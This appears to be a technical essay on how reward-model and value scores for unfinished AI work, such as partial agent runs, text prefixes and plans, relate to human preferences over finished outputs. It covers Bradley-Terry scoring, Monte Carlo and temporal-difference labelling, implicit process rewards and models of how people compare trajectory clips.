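# What Human Preferences Mean for States That Humans Never Evaluate

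## How judgments of finished work came to score unfinished work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains AI systems using people's judgments of the systems' outputs. People usually compare two finished outputs, such as two complete answers to the same question, and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a numerical score to these choices and then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. A finished output can also be a whole conversation or the complete run of an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

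Developers now also want scores for unfinished work. Software that searches for a good answer has to choose which half-written answer to continue, and a training procedure has to work out which of an agent's actions led to its final success. Both need a score for an unfinished state, meaning any point before completion, and usually nobody has compared that state with another. Such a score is easy to compute but harder to interpret.

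A user tells a coding agent that an invoicing program leaves the last day of each month out of its totals, and asks for a fix. The agent will read files, edit code and run tests, then hand over a patch (a set of changes to the code), which the user will accept or reject. Halfway through, the agent has correctly rewritten the faulty date comparison, but it has not yet run any tests or found a second file that contains the same faulty line. The user never sees the work at this stage, so they have no opinion of it.

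### From comparisons to a score

Suppose the agent produces two patches and the user prefers patch A to patch B. That is a preference comparison, and the standard way to turn many of them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

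$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives the more familiar form

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_i$ is the item's score. If patch A scores 2 and patch B scores 1, the user should pick A about 73% of the time. The prediction is the same if the scores are 102 and 101, since only the difference counts. A score of 2 therefore says how patch A would fare against patch B. It does not say whether the user would accept patch A.

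A reward model is a model that learns such scores from human comparisons, so that it can also score patches that no user has compared. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) and returns one number. For a request $x$, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$, training minimises

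$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the user's chosen patch one point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the rejected patch one point higher. When the comparisons cover only finished patches, this formula does not constrain the score of half a patch. The reward model still gives half a patch a score, because it computes the score at the last token of whatever text it receives.

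### Policies, values and advantages

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, usually a model, that chooses the next action or token. The coding agent's policy is its language model, which chooses to run the tests based on the files so far. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the system passes through, in this case from the bug report to the patch. A partial trajectory, such as the half-finished fix, stops before the end.

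The value of an unfinished state is the expected final reward under a stated continuation policy, which is the policy that one assumes will complete the work. Let the reward $R$ be 1 if the user accepts the patch and 0 otherwise. Then for a state $s$, an action $a$ and a continuation policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s,a], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

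The last quantity is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average action from the same state. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a training method for agents, gives the same definitions in a more general form, where rewards can arrive at every step and count for less the later they come.

As an invented example, suppose that from the halfway point the agent searches for other copies of the faulty line two-thirds of the time, and users then accept 80% of its patches. The rest of the time it hands over the patch immediately, and users accept 20%. The value of the state is $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.2) = 0.6$, so searching has an advantage of +0.2 and handing over has an advantage of −0.4. (Some researchers measure advantage against the best action instead, which gives 0 and −0.6.) If the agent always searched, the value of the state would rise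 to 0.8, even though the code at the halfway point would be the same.

When the reward is acceptance, a value is the probability of acceptance and has a natural zero. A Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary zero, so if developers use a reward model's score as the final reward, the value's zero is arbitrary too. The advantage is unaffected because it is the difference between two values, and any constant added to every score cancels.

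### Four kinds of unevaluated state

A text prefix is the beginning of an answer, cut off at some token. In the bug fix, it might be the agent's closing explanation, broken off mid-sentence. A reader can often tell how the answer will continue, but the prefix wasn't written to be read on its own.

A plan is different because it is a complete document, even though nobody has done the work it describes. The coding agent might write "find the date comparison, correct it, search for copies, run the tests" before it opens a file, and a user could reasonably judge that plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, giving it the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not the execution. The model is instructed to judge whether the plan was a good strategy when it was written, regardless of what happened afterwards. *PEARL* (2026) uses a much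 narrower standard to reward plans in training, which is whether the planned tool at each step matches the one in a reference plan. This reward can be computed without executing the plan or asking anyone to judge it.

A partial agent run includes more than text, since by the halfway point the coding agent has changed a real file, which affects the rest of the run. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a predictor that monitors such a run, stops it once its confidence in the result is high enough, and records its own prediction in place of the benchmark's pass or fail. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a similar predictor for coding agents that forecasts the result of the final tests. Its scores work for ranking runs stopped at the same length but work badly for comparing early and late points of one run, because longer runs receive higher scores whether or not they will succeed.

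The remaining kind is reasoning that raters never see. A model may work through a problem at length before it answers, but the person comparing two answers sees only the answers. *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation* (2026) is an extreme case. Its intermediate reasoning consists of a language model's internal vectors, not words, and a second model scores these vectors before any code exists. The target for the score is the average quality of the programs that follow, measured automatically. Raters could not read the vectors even if they saw them, so people cannot be asked to compare them directly.

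### Where systems use the scores

In guided decoding, a scorer steers a language model while it writes. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) applies this to a model that answers questions about images. The method samples several continuations of a partial response, scores each, keeps the best and repeats. The position of the cut matters, because a good response that breaks off in the middle of a word can score below a worse one. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) checks how well partial scores track final ones, using 50 prompts from a dataset of human preferences. A reward model's score after the first block of text correlated at 0.51 with its score for the finished response, and its score after the third block correlated at 0.97. Some of that rise is automatic, since each block brings the partial response closer to the finished one. No person judged the partial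 responses, so the check compares the reward model only with itself.

Tree search extends several partial trajectories and drops the weak ones. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses it on competition mathematics. In each of four rounds, the search adds up to 2,048 tokens to each solution, scores the partial solutions and discards the lowest-scoring quarter. *KARL* (2026) applies the idea to agents that look up information. A small value model estimates the probability that the agent will reach a correct answer from each of two candidate next steps, and the search takes the step with the higher probability.

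There is a mathematical reason for searching this way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) considers a search that commits to one prefix $z$ and returns one completion $Y$. The best possible score for the prefix is then its expected quality when finished,

$$Q^{\star}(z) = \mathbb{E}[U_x(Y) \mid x, z],$$

where $U_x$ measures how good a finished answer to $x$ is. This is the value again. It stops being the right score once the search collects several completions and chooses among them or combines them, because the worth of another completion then depends on those already in hand. If the coding agent already has one decent patch, a risky attempt at a different fix may be worth more than a near-copy of the first, even if the near-copy is likelier to succeed. So the purpose of a search can change the correct score for a state even when the forecast for that state is perfect.

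In reinforcement learning, the scorer is often a value network, or critic, which trains alongside the policy and provides the estimates used to compute each advantage. Chen and colleagues' VETTA critic estimates one value before each of the agent's turns and another before each token, and learns both from the task environment's rewards. Some training methods also stop runs early and use value estimates in place of the missing endings, as ByteDance Seed's *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) does for mathematics problems. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network, is fast becoming the standard method for agents. It runs the same task several times to the end and compares the final rewards. Plain GRPO never scores an unfinished state. It gives every action in a run the same credit, so the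 edit that fixed the date comparison gets no more credit than a pointless file listing.

Step rewards are one answer to that problem. They often come from a process reward model, which scores individual steps or unfinished states. Lambert notes that the usual labels, −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct, describe the step and not necessarily whether the work is on the right path. An outcome reward model also gives a number at every token, but it learns only from the final result, and each number predicts whether the answer will be correct. Developers can also label a step by having a model finish the work from there many times and counting the successes. A step's correctness and the work's likely success can differ, as with the coding agent's edit, which is correct even though the patch may well fail because of the second file.

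Scorers for current agents differ in how much of the run they receive. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (vivo AI Lab, 2026) describes an agent that operates phones. A language model rates each of the agent's actions +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushed the task off course. The model receives the whole run, including later screens, so these ratings can only be made after the run ends. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorer for data-analysis agents that receives only the history so far and the step's immediate result. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to an error that the agent cannot recover from, and 0.5 to an error that the agent can still correct, such as a wrong file name that produces a useful error message.

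*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to fix software bugs and uses one scorer for both finished and unfinished work. The scorer is called a process reward model, but during training it scores only completed runs. It learns from pairs of runs in which one passed the tests and the other failed, or in which a language model preferred one based on a written list of criteria. When the trained agent is at work, the same scorer rates the partial trajectory that each candidate action would create, and the agent takes the action whose trajectory scores highest. The scorer therefore has to judge unfinished runs, which its training pairs did not contain.

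### A person's preference and a checker's pass

In the invoicing example, the reward is the user's decision, but in most of the systems above it is a correct answer, a completed task or a set of passing tests. Papers call all of these "reward", and the mathematics of value is the same for each, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often project maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches intended to fix real bugs, without being told which patches were AI-written. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had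 already merged). Their objections ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The patches came from models of 2024 and 2025, so the share may well be different now, and the models had no chance to revise after feedback. The gap is still large enough that predicting whether a patch will pass tests is not a substitute for predicting whether maintainers will accept it.

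Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a project's history can reject valid solutions, because their writers only wanted to confirm one particular change. In a small check, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues.

The word "preference" does not always refer to human judgment. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares agent runs without any human judgments, using a fixed rule that favours whichever run reached the same progress sooner, and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

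In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding agent with rewards based on users' responses. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Such feedback would be clearer, as they say, but it would also come after a longer stretch of unfinished work.

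### Three views of the score

Suppose a scorer gives the half-finished invoicing fix a 0.6. On the first view, the number is a prediction of how the user will judge the patch once the agent has finished it. On the second, it represents people's own judgment of partial work, such as a reviewer's opinion that correcting the date comparison was a sound move. On the third, it is a separate quantity that the user's choices between finished patches do not determine, so setting it requires a further assumption.

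## First view: the score forecasts how the finished work will be judged

If the 0.6 for the half-finished invoicing fix is a forecast, the user would accept about 60% of the patches that the agent might produce from this point. Such a score is the value of the state, which one can also write as a sum over the finished outputs $y$ that might follow from the unfinished state $s$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{y} P_{\pi}(y \mid s)\,R(y).$$

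Here $P_{\pi}(y \mid s)$ is the chance that the continuation policy $\pi$ turns $s$ into $y$, and $R(y)$ is the user's judgment of $y$. Since $P_{\pi}$ describes the agent and $R$ is a preference people actually have, the formula extends their preferences to unfinished work without asking them anything new. We can test the score by letting the agent finish and seeing what the user does. The score at each step must equal the average score one step later, and after the last step it is the user's verdict.

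### A half-finished patch as a lottery

Expected-utility theory offers a reason to average the final judgments and not combine them in some other way. Once the continuation policy is fixed, the halfway state works like a lottery ticket whose prizes are finished patches. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers preferences over lotteries, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to the histories of an agent. It assumes four things about a person's preferences:

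- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: the rankings never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip for an apple or chocolate to a flip of the same coin for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if someone ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes a flip for apple or chocolate exactly as good as a certain banana.

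A person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

Suppose the user prefers a full fix to a patch that repairs only one of the two files, and prefers that patch to one that breaks the program. Give the full fix a utility of 1 and the broken program 0. If the user is indifferent between the one-file repair and a gamble with a 30% chance of the full fix and a 70% chance of breakage, the one-file repair has a utility of 0.3. Now suppose that from the halfway point the agent produces the full fix 60% of the time, the one-file repair 30% and breakage 10%. The halfway state then has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69. The user has never looked at this state, but if they accept the axioms, they must consider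 it exactly as good as a 69% chance of the full fix and breakage otherwise.

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) defines preferences over "prospects", each of which is a state together with the policy followed from it, and applies the axioms to lotteries over them. He assumes that the history before the state doesn't matter, so the user's preferences can't depend on how the agent reached the halfway point unless the state's description includes it. Pitis concedes that real preferences over prospects are hard to express, because an agent only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state. To compare prospects that begin in different states, he imagines a designer choosing the agent's starting point from behind a veil of ignorance. The axioms are therefore a standard of consistency, and nobody has observed users meeting it for half-finished work.

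The theorem assigns a value to the whole lottery and does not divide that value among the steps. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a sum of step rewards can represent someone's preferences over trajectories only if those preferences satisfy one more axiom. The first view does not require that axiom because it needs rewards only for finished outputs.

Real people may also break the independence axiom. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, with artificial users instead of humans comparing actions that had uncertain results. Some of these users gave rare events such as collisions more weight than their probability warranted, as people do in many experiments. A learner that assumed expected utility then chose worse actions than one that modelled the users' attitude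 to risk, probably because it mistook that attitude for a dislike of particular outcomes. When the users did follow expected utility, the simpler learner did better. If real users also give small chances of disaster extra weight, a plain average will rate a half-finished fix with a 1% chance of deleting the invoices higher than the users themselves would.

### The scale objection

If all that matters is whether the user accepts the patch, the average is easy to justify. There are only two outcomes, so the better lottery is the one with the higher chance of acceptance. The average is harder to justify when the final reward is a reward model's score.

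People produce those scores by choosing between finished outputs, not between gambles. The Bradley-Terry model uses how often people choose one output over another to estimate how much better it is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives assumptions under which this works: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias, and the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with the same spread. Scores are then measured relative to the spread of these biases. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of how this can go wrong. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Because people make both choices equally often, the Bradley-Terry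 model treats the two differences in quality as equally large.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order does no harm if the goal is to predict which finished patch people will choose, but it can change which unfinished state has the higher average, because an average depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose three finished patches score 4, 1 and 0. One unfinished state always leads to the patch that scores 1. A second leads to the 4 with probability 0.3 and to the 0 otherwise, so its average is 1.2 and it looks better. The logistic function keeps the patches in the same order but changes their scores to 0.98, 0.73 and 0.50. The average is then 0.73 for the first state and 0.64 for the second, so the first looks better.

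*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues for one such rescaling, which measures each score from a baseline and then applies the logarithm of the logistic function. Improvements to answers that are already good then count for less. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces the score with the output's rank, from 0 to 1, among a base model's outputs. Stretching the original scores doesn't change this rank, but treating an output at the 90th percentile as worth nine times one at the 10th is still an assumption. A better scale also wouldn't correct biases in the choices used to learn the scores. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a habit such as favouring familiar formats can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and that choices alone cannot distinguish such habits from what people would want on reflection.

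One way to get a scale is to ask people how strongly they prefer one response to another. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much labelers would pay to replace one response with another. The amounts clustered more tightly than the Bradley-Terry model implies. In a small test, labelers chose between two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on simple choices. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar matters equally.

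Choices between gambles would match the theorem more closely. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a standard method from economics, in which people see a list of safe and risky options with steadily improving odds and mark where they would switch to the risky one. An agent could similarly ask its user how much risk of a missed flight they would accept for a shorter trip. In one set of experiments with money, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse. Risk aversion is consistent with the axioms, because a second dollar can be worth less to someone than the first, but it means that the utility scale has to come from choices under risk. The expected-utility argument therefore justifies averaging utilities, and it justifies averaging Bradley-Terry scores only if gaps in those scores also measure the risks people would take.

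### Estimating the value by finishing the work

The most direct way to get the score is to finish the work repeatedly and count how often the result is good, which researchers call Monte Carlo labelling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) popularised this method for language models in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step in a maths solution as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a model complete the solution eight times from each step and checked the answers.

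For the invoicing fix, a developer would save the files and the agent's context at the halfway point, run the agent from there ten times and show the user all ten patches. If the user accepts six, the estimate is 0.6, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15.$$

The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take about 96 continuations. Comparing two states is even harder, because with ten continuations each, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 0.22, which is larger than the 0.2 advantage of searching for the second file in the earlier example. The estimate of 0.6 also applies only to this continuation policy.

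Wang and colleagues considered a soft label, which is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. They trained on hard labels, which fit easily into ordinary language-model training. With eight continuations, however, a state that succeeds 10% of the time gets a hard label of 1 in 57% of cases, and one that succeeds 25% of the time gets a 1 in 90%. A scorer trained on these labels learns to estimate the chance that at least one continuation succeeds, so its outputs are too high to be forecasts of a single attempt. They may still be good enough to pick out the better solutions. Using them to reward each step in reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 31.3% when the reward came only at the end.

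Labeling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 completions, and for a coding agent each completion is a whole run. No user will judge hundreds of patches to label one run, so in practice an automatic check does the judging, and the label forecasts the result of that check. Some states cannot be replayed at all, such as those after the agent has sent an email.

### Learning from the next forecast

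Temporal-difference learning is cheaper because it needs only the original run. Instead of waiting for many endings, it moves each forecast towards the one that comes after it. When the only reward arrives at the end, the correction at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the actual reward $R$ taking the place of $V(s_{t+1})$ at the last step. Suppose the scorer gives the halfway state 0.6, the agent then finds the second file, and the scorer gives the new state 0.8. The correction is +0.2, so training raises the score of the halfway state. The user's verdict enters only at the end, and over many runs its influence works backwards. The weakness is that early forecasts learn from later ones, which may themselves be wrong.

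Generalized advantage estimation is a compromise that adds up all the later corrections, multiplying each by a further factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for every step of distance. If the user accepts the patch right after the 0.8 forecast, the two corrections are 0.2 and 0.2. The new target for the halfway state is then 0.8 (the next forecast) with $\lambda = 0$, 1 (the verdict) with $\lambda = 1$, and 0.99 with $\lambda = 0.95$.

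Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, used that last setting to train a process reward model for agents that shop on a simulated website, move through a grid world and craft items in a text game. The outcome was success in the task or the simulator's own reward, with no human preferences involved. They argue that an agent's actions are rarely just correct or incorrect, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can usually go back. Their scorer therefore learns two things, which they call promise (the expected success after an action) and progress (the change in expected success since the previous action). If $M_t$ is the model's score for step $t$ and $\hat{Q}_t$ is the training target, the loss is

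$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\big)^2 + \beta\big[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\big]^2,$$

averaged over steps, where $\beta$ sets the weight on progress.

The progress term adds no new information, because a model that matched every target would bring both terms to zero. It changes how heavily different errors are penalized. It adds no penalty if a scorer is 0.1 too high at every step, but a heavy one if the scorer is 0.1 too high at one step and 0.1 too low at the next. This suits a search, which only has to compare possible next actions. The change in score can be treated as the advantage only if an action fully determines what happens next. When a tool returns unpredictable results, a rise in the score may be luck.

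In a search on the shopping task, AgentPRM reached 76.0% success, compared with 54.5% for a scorer trained with each run's final reward as the label for every step. A version with Monte Carlo labels reached 70.5% and used 1.9 times as many tokens. But the Monte Carlo labels were hard labels and the test had only 100 tasks, so the comparison does not show that temporal-difference targets work better than a plain average over continuations.

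A scorer can also be trained to put steps in the right order without matching exact probabilities. Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, define a step's score as the log-odds of reaching the correct answer to a maths problem, so a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.41 and 0.8 becomes 1.39. They prove that scores should rise with each further correct step and fall with each further wrong one, with a wide gap between the two groups. A correct step raises the score because it removes the risk of a mistake at that step, which the earlier forecast had to include. The proof assumes an ideal policy that usually follows a correct step with another and succeeds more often from correct states than from wrong ones. Training on this ranking raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 39.8% to 51.4% when the scorer was used to pick among a larger model's solutions. For the invoicing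 fix, the ranking implies that the correct date edit should raise the score, but not by how much. The rise may be small if the agent tends to hand over too early.

### Step values from finished outputs alone

All of these methods train a scorer on unfinished states. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, argue that a model trained only on finished outputs already contains step values, provided that one writes the reward as

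$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This measures how much likelier the trained model $\pi_\theta$ makes the response $y$ than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, usually the same model before training. The $\beta$ here is a scaling constant, unrelated to the one in AgentPRM. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the reward is a sum over tokens, and one can stop the sum anywhere. The sum up to token $t$ satisfies

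$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big].$$

The proof averages the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the reference model's continuations. Everything after the prefix cancels because the trained model's probabilities for the continuations add up to one. The result therefore holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the scores of prefixes agree with the scores of finished outputs, but not that either set of scores is right, which has to be tested by experiments on real prefixes.

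The average is also exponential, so it lies between the mean reward of the continuations and the maximum, nearer the mean when $\beta$ is large and nearer the maximum when it is small. If the final reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the implicit score, ignoring a constant shift, is 0.71 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 for $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of average and shows that it can be read both as an optimistic summary of what the reference model would write and as a pessimistic summary of what the optimally trained model would write. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model succeeds 60% of the time and the trained model about 80%. The score of 0.71 lies between them, so an implicit score of this kind is not the chance that either model will succeed.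 If the rewards come from human comparisons, the scale objection applies here too, since an exponential average depends even more on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

Yuan and colleagues tested the implicit scorer on maths problems, where the outcome was whether the answer was correct. It chose among finished solutions better than a re-implementation of Math-Shepherd did. Collecting the step labels for Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation as training on whole responses, and adding those labels to the implicit scorer did not improve it further.

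Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, extend the idea to agents. When a tool or a user can respond unpredictably, the log-ratios no longer add up to the reward of the run. Oh and colleagues show that each one still equals an advantage. Suppose training maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the reference model. The best possible policy then satisfies

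$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $V^*$ is an exponential average like the one above. They call this quantity the progress advantage. If the coding agent searched for other copies of the faulty line half the time before training and does so 80% of the time afterwards, searching has an advantage of $0.47\beta$. Handing over immediately, which fell from 50% to 20%, has one of $-0.92\beta$.

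The derivation assumes that training reached the exact optimum of that penalised objective, that the reference model gives every action some probability, and that the analyst has the right reference model. Developers rarely publish the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started, so Oh and colleagues mostly use a public base model instead. They acknowledge that outsiders can hardly check whether a public model is near the optimum. Many current training methods have no explicit penalty and instead limit how far each update can move the model. Oh and colleagues prove that a tight enough limit keeps the model close to the reference, which is weaker than proving that the model solves the penalised problem. The advantage also always depends on the developer's reward, which may be given for passing tests rather than for a user's acceptance.

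The scores are still useful with these approximations. Oh and colleagues had two models attempt agent tasks eight times each and used the progress advantage to pick one attempt. Averaged across four benchmarks, the chosen attempts succeeded 38.8% of the time for the smaller model and 62.1% for the larger, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for an average attempt. On one benchmark, both models did better by taking their most likely action each time. The results depend on the rule for combining token scores into a score for the run. Oh and colleagues chose the best rule for each task, though they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

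They tested the choice of reference by training a small model on two puzzle games, so they knew the true starting checkpoint. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable results, using that checkpoint as the reference led to a successful pick for every puzzle that had a successful attempt. Using the public base model was only 4.1 points better than picking at random, and blending it with the trained model closed about 60% of the gap to the true reference. In FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80% of the time, all three references gave similar gains and fell well short of a perfect choice.

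## Second view: people have their own judgments of steps and partial work

The first view derives scores for unfinished work from judgments of finished work. But people can also judge unfinished work directly. On the second view, these judgments are preferences in their own right, so researchers should collect them and fit scores to them.

### Judging clips

In an early and influential system of this kind, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare video clips of one to two seconds, cut from the middle of a simulated robot's movements or an Atari game. Most raters were contractors with a short description of the task, and they needed three to five seconds per answer. The researchers then trained a reward model to score each moment, assuming that a rater's choice depends on each clip's total score. With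 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function.

The contractors were told to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. If they followed these instructions, their choices reflect what they thought of the events themselves, not a forecast of what would happen next.

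There are signs that the learned rewards still reflected what was likely to happen later. On the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that it had learned to credit behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) cites this result as a hint that people look ahead when they choose. The result can't show that, because a program made those comparisons by picking whichever clip had the higher true reward. The program compared whole clips, which probably led the reward model to credit the steps before a high reward as well as the step that earned it.

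Better evidence comes from the racing game Enduro, where human raters judged the play. They tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their judgments outperformed one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's real score. This was a single training run, and the instructions told raters to reward passing cars. Still, the raters seem to have treated getting closer as good before the agent had passed any car.

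### Three models of the choice

Let $h$ be a partial trajectory that starts in state $s_0$, contains the actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ and stops in state $s_T$. The main models of how people compare such clips all give $h$ a score $G(h)$ and then use the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a person picks $h$ over $h'$ with probability $\sigma(G(h) - G(h'))$. They disagree about the score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
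\text{partial return:}\quad & G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) \\
\text{cumulative advantage:}\quad & G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big] \\
\text{bootstrapped return:}\quad & G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)
\end{aligned}
$$

Partial return, the model that Christiano and colleagues used, adds up the rewards inside the clip and leaves out what comes after. Cumulative advantage comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), who call its negative "regret". It compares each action with the best available one, so no action can score above zero. Bootstrapped return, which Marklund and Van Roy proposed, is the partial return plus the person's own estimate $V(s_T)$ of the rewards still to come, and that estimate may be wrong.

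When every action has a predictable result, most of the terms in the cumulative advantage cancel and leave

$$G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0).$$

This resembles the bootstrapped return, but it subtracts the value of the starting state and assumes the best possible continuation instead of whatever the person expects.

Suppose a person compares clips of two coding agents, which are rewarded only when the user accepts a patch. The careless agent starts from a position where the best continuation would win acceptance 95% of the time, then makes a mistake that lowers this to 85%. The careful agent starts at 60% and makes no mistakes. Partial return scores both clips at zero because neither contains any reward. Cumulative advantage is higher for the careful agent (0 versus −0.10), while bootstrapped return with accurate estimates is higher for the careless one (0.85 versus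 0.60). The person could reasonably call either clip "better", since the careful agent did better work but the careless agent ended in a better position.

The models make different predictions only about unfinished work, so comparisons of finished work can't settle which model is right. Two finished patches for the same bug report begin in the same state, and there is no further reward to estimate after the end. Knox and colleagues point out that cumulative advantage then reduces to partial return if actions have predictable results, as does bootstrapped return.

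Partial return has a further problem when all clips have the same length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both clips' scores equally, so the predicted choices stay the same, but it can reverse the goal. For example, a robot that loses a point per step will hurry to its destination, but if the added constant makes it gain a point per step instead, it can earn more by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that cumulative advantage avoids this problem. If people choose according to that model, a learner with unlimited choices can always recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The proof doesn't show that people actually choose this way.

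### The treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference between the models with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Each step gives a reward of −1. Path A takes one step to the left, and path B takes two steps towards the treasure by the ordinary route, so their partial returns are −1 and −2. A person who chose by partial return would tend to pick A. Most people would pick B because it brings the robot closer to the treasure.

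Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, the treasure is in the rightmost cell and is worth 10, and the robot starts in the second cell from the left. After path B, the robot needs three more steps, so the remaining value is 10 − 3 = 7 and the bootstrapped return is 7 − 2 = 5. After path A, it is at the left end and needs six more steps, so the remaining value is 10 − 6 = 4 and the bootstrapped return is 4 − 1 = 3, lower than path B's.

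Now suppose the person wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot that exits on the left reappears on the right. They think path A ends one step from the treasure, with a remaining value of 9 and a bootstrapped return of 8. They choose A, though their goal hasn't changed.

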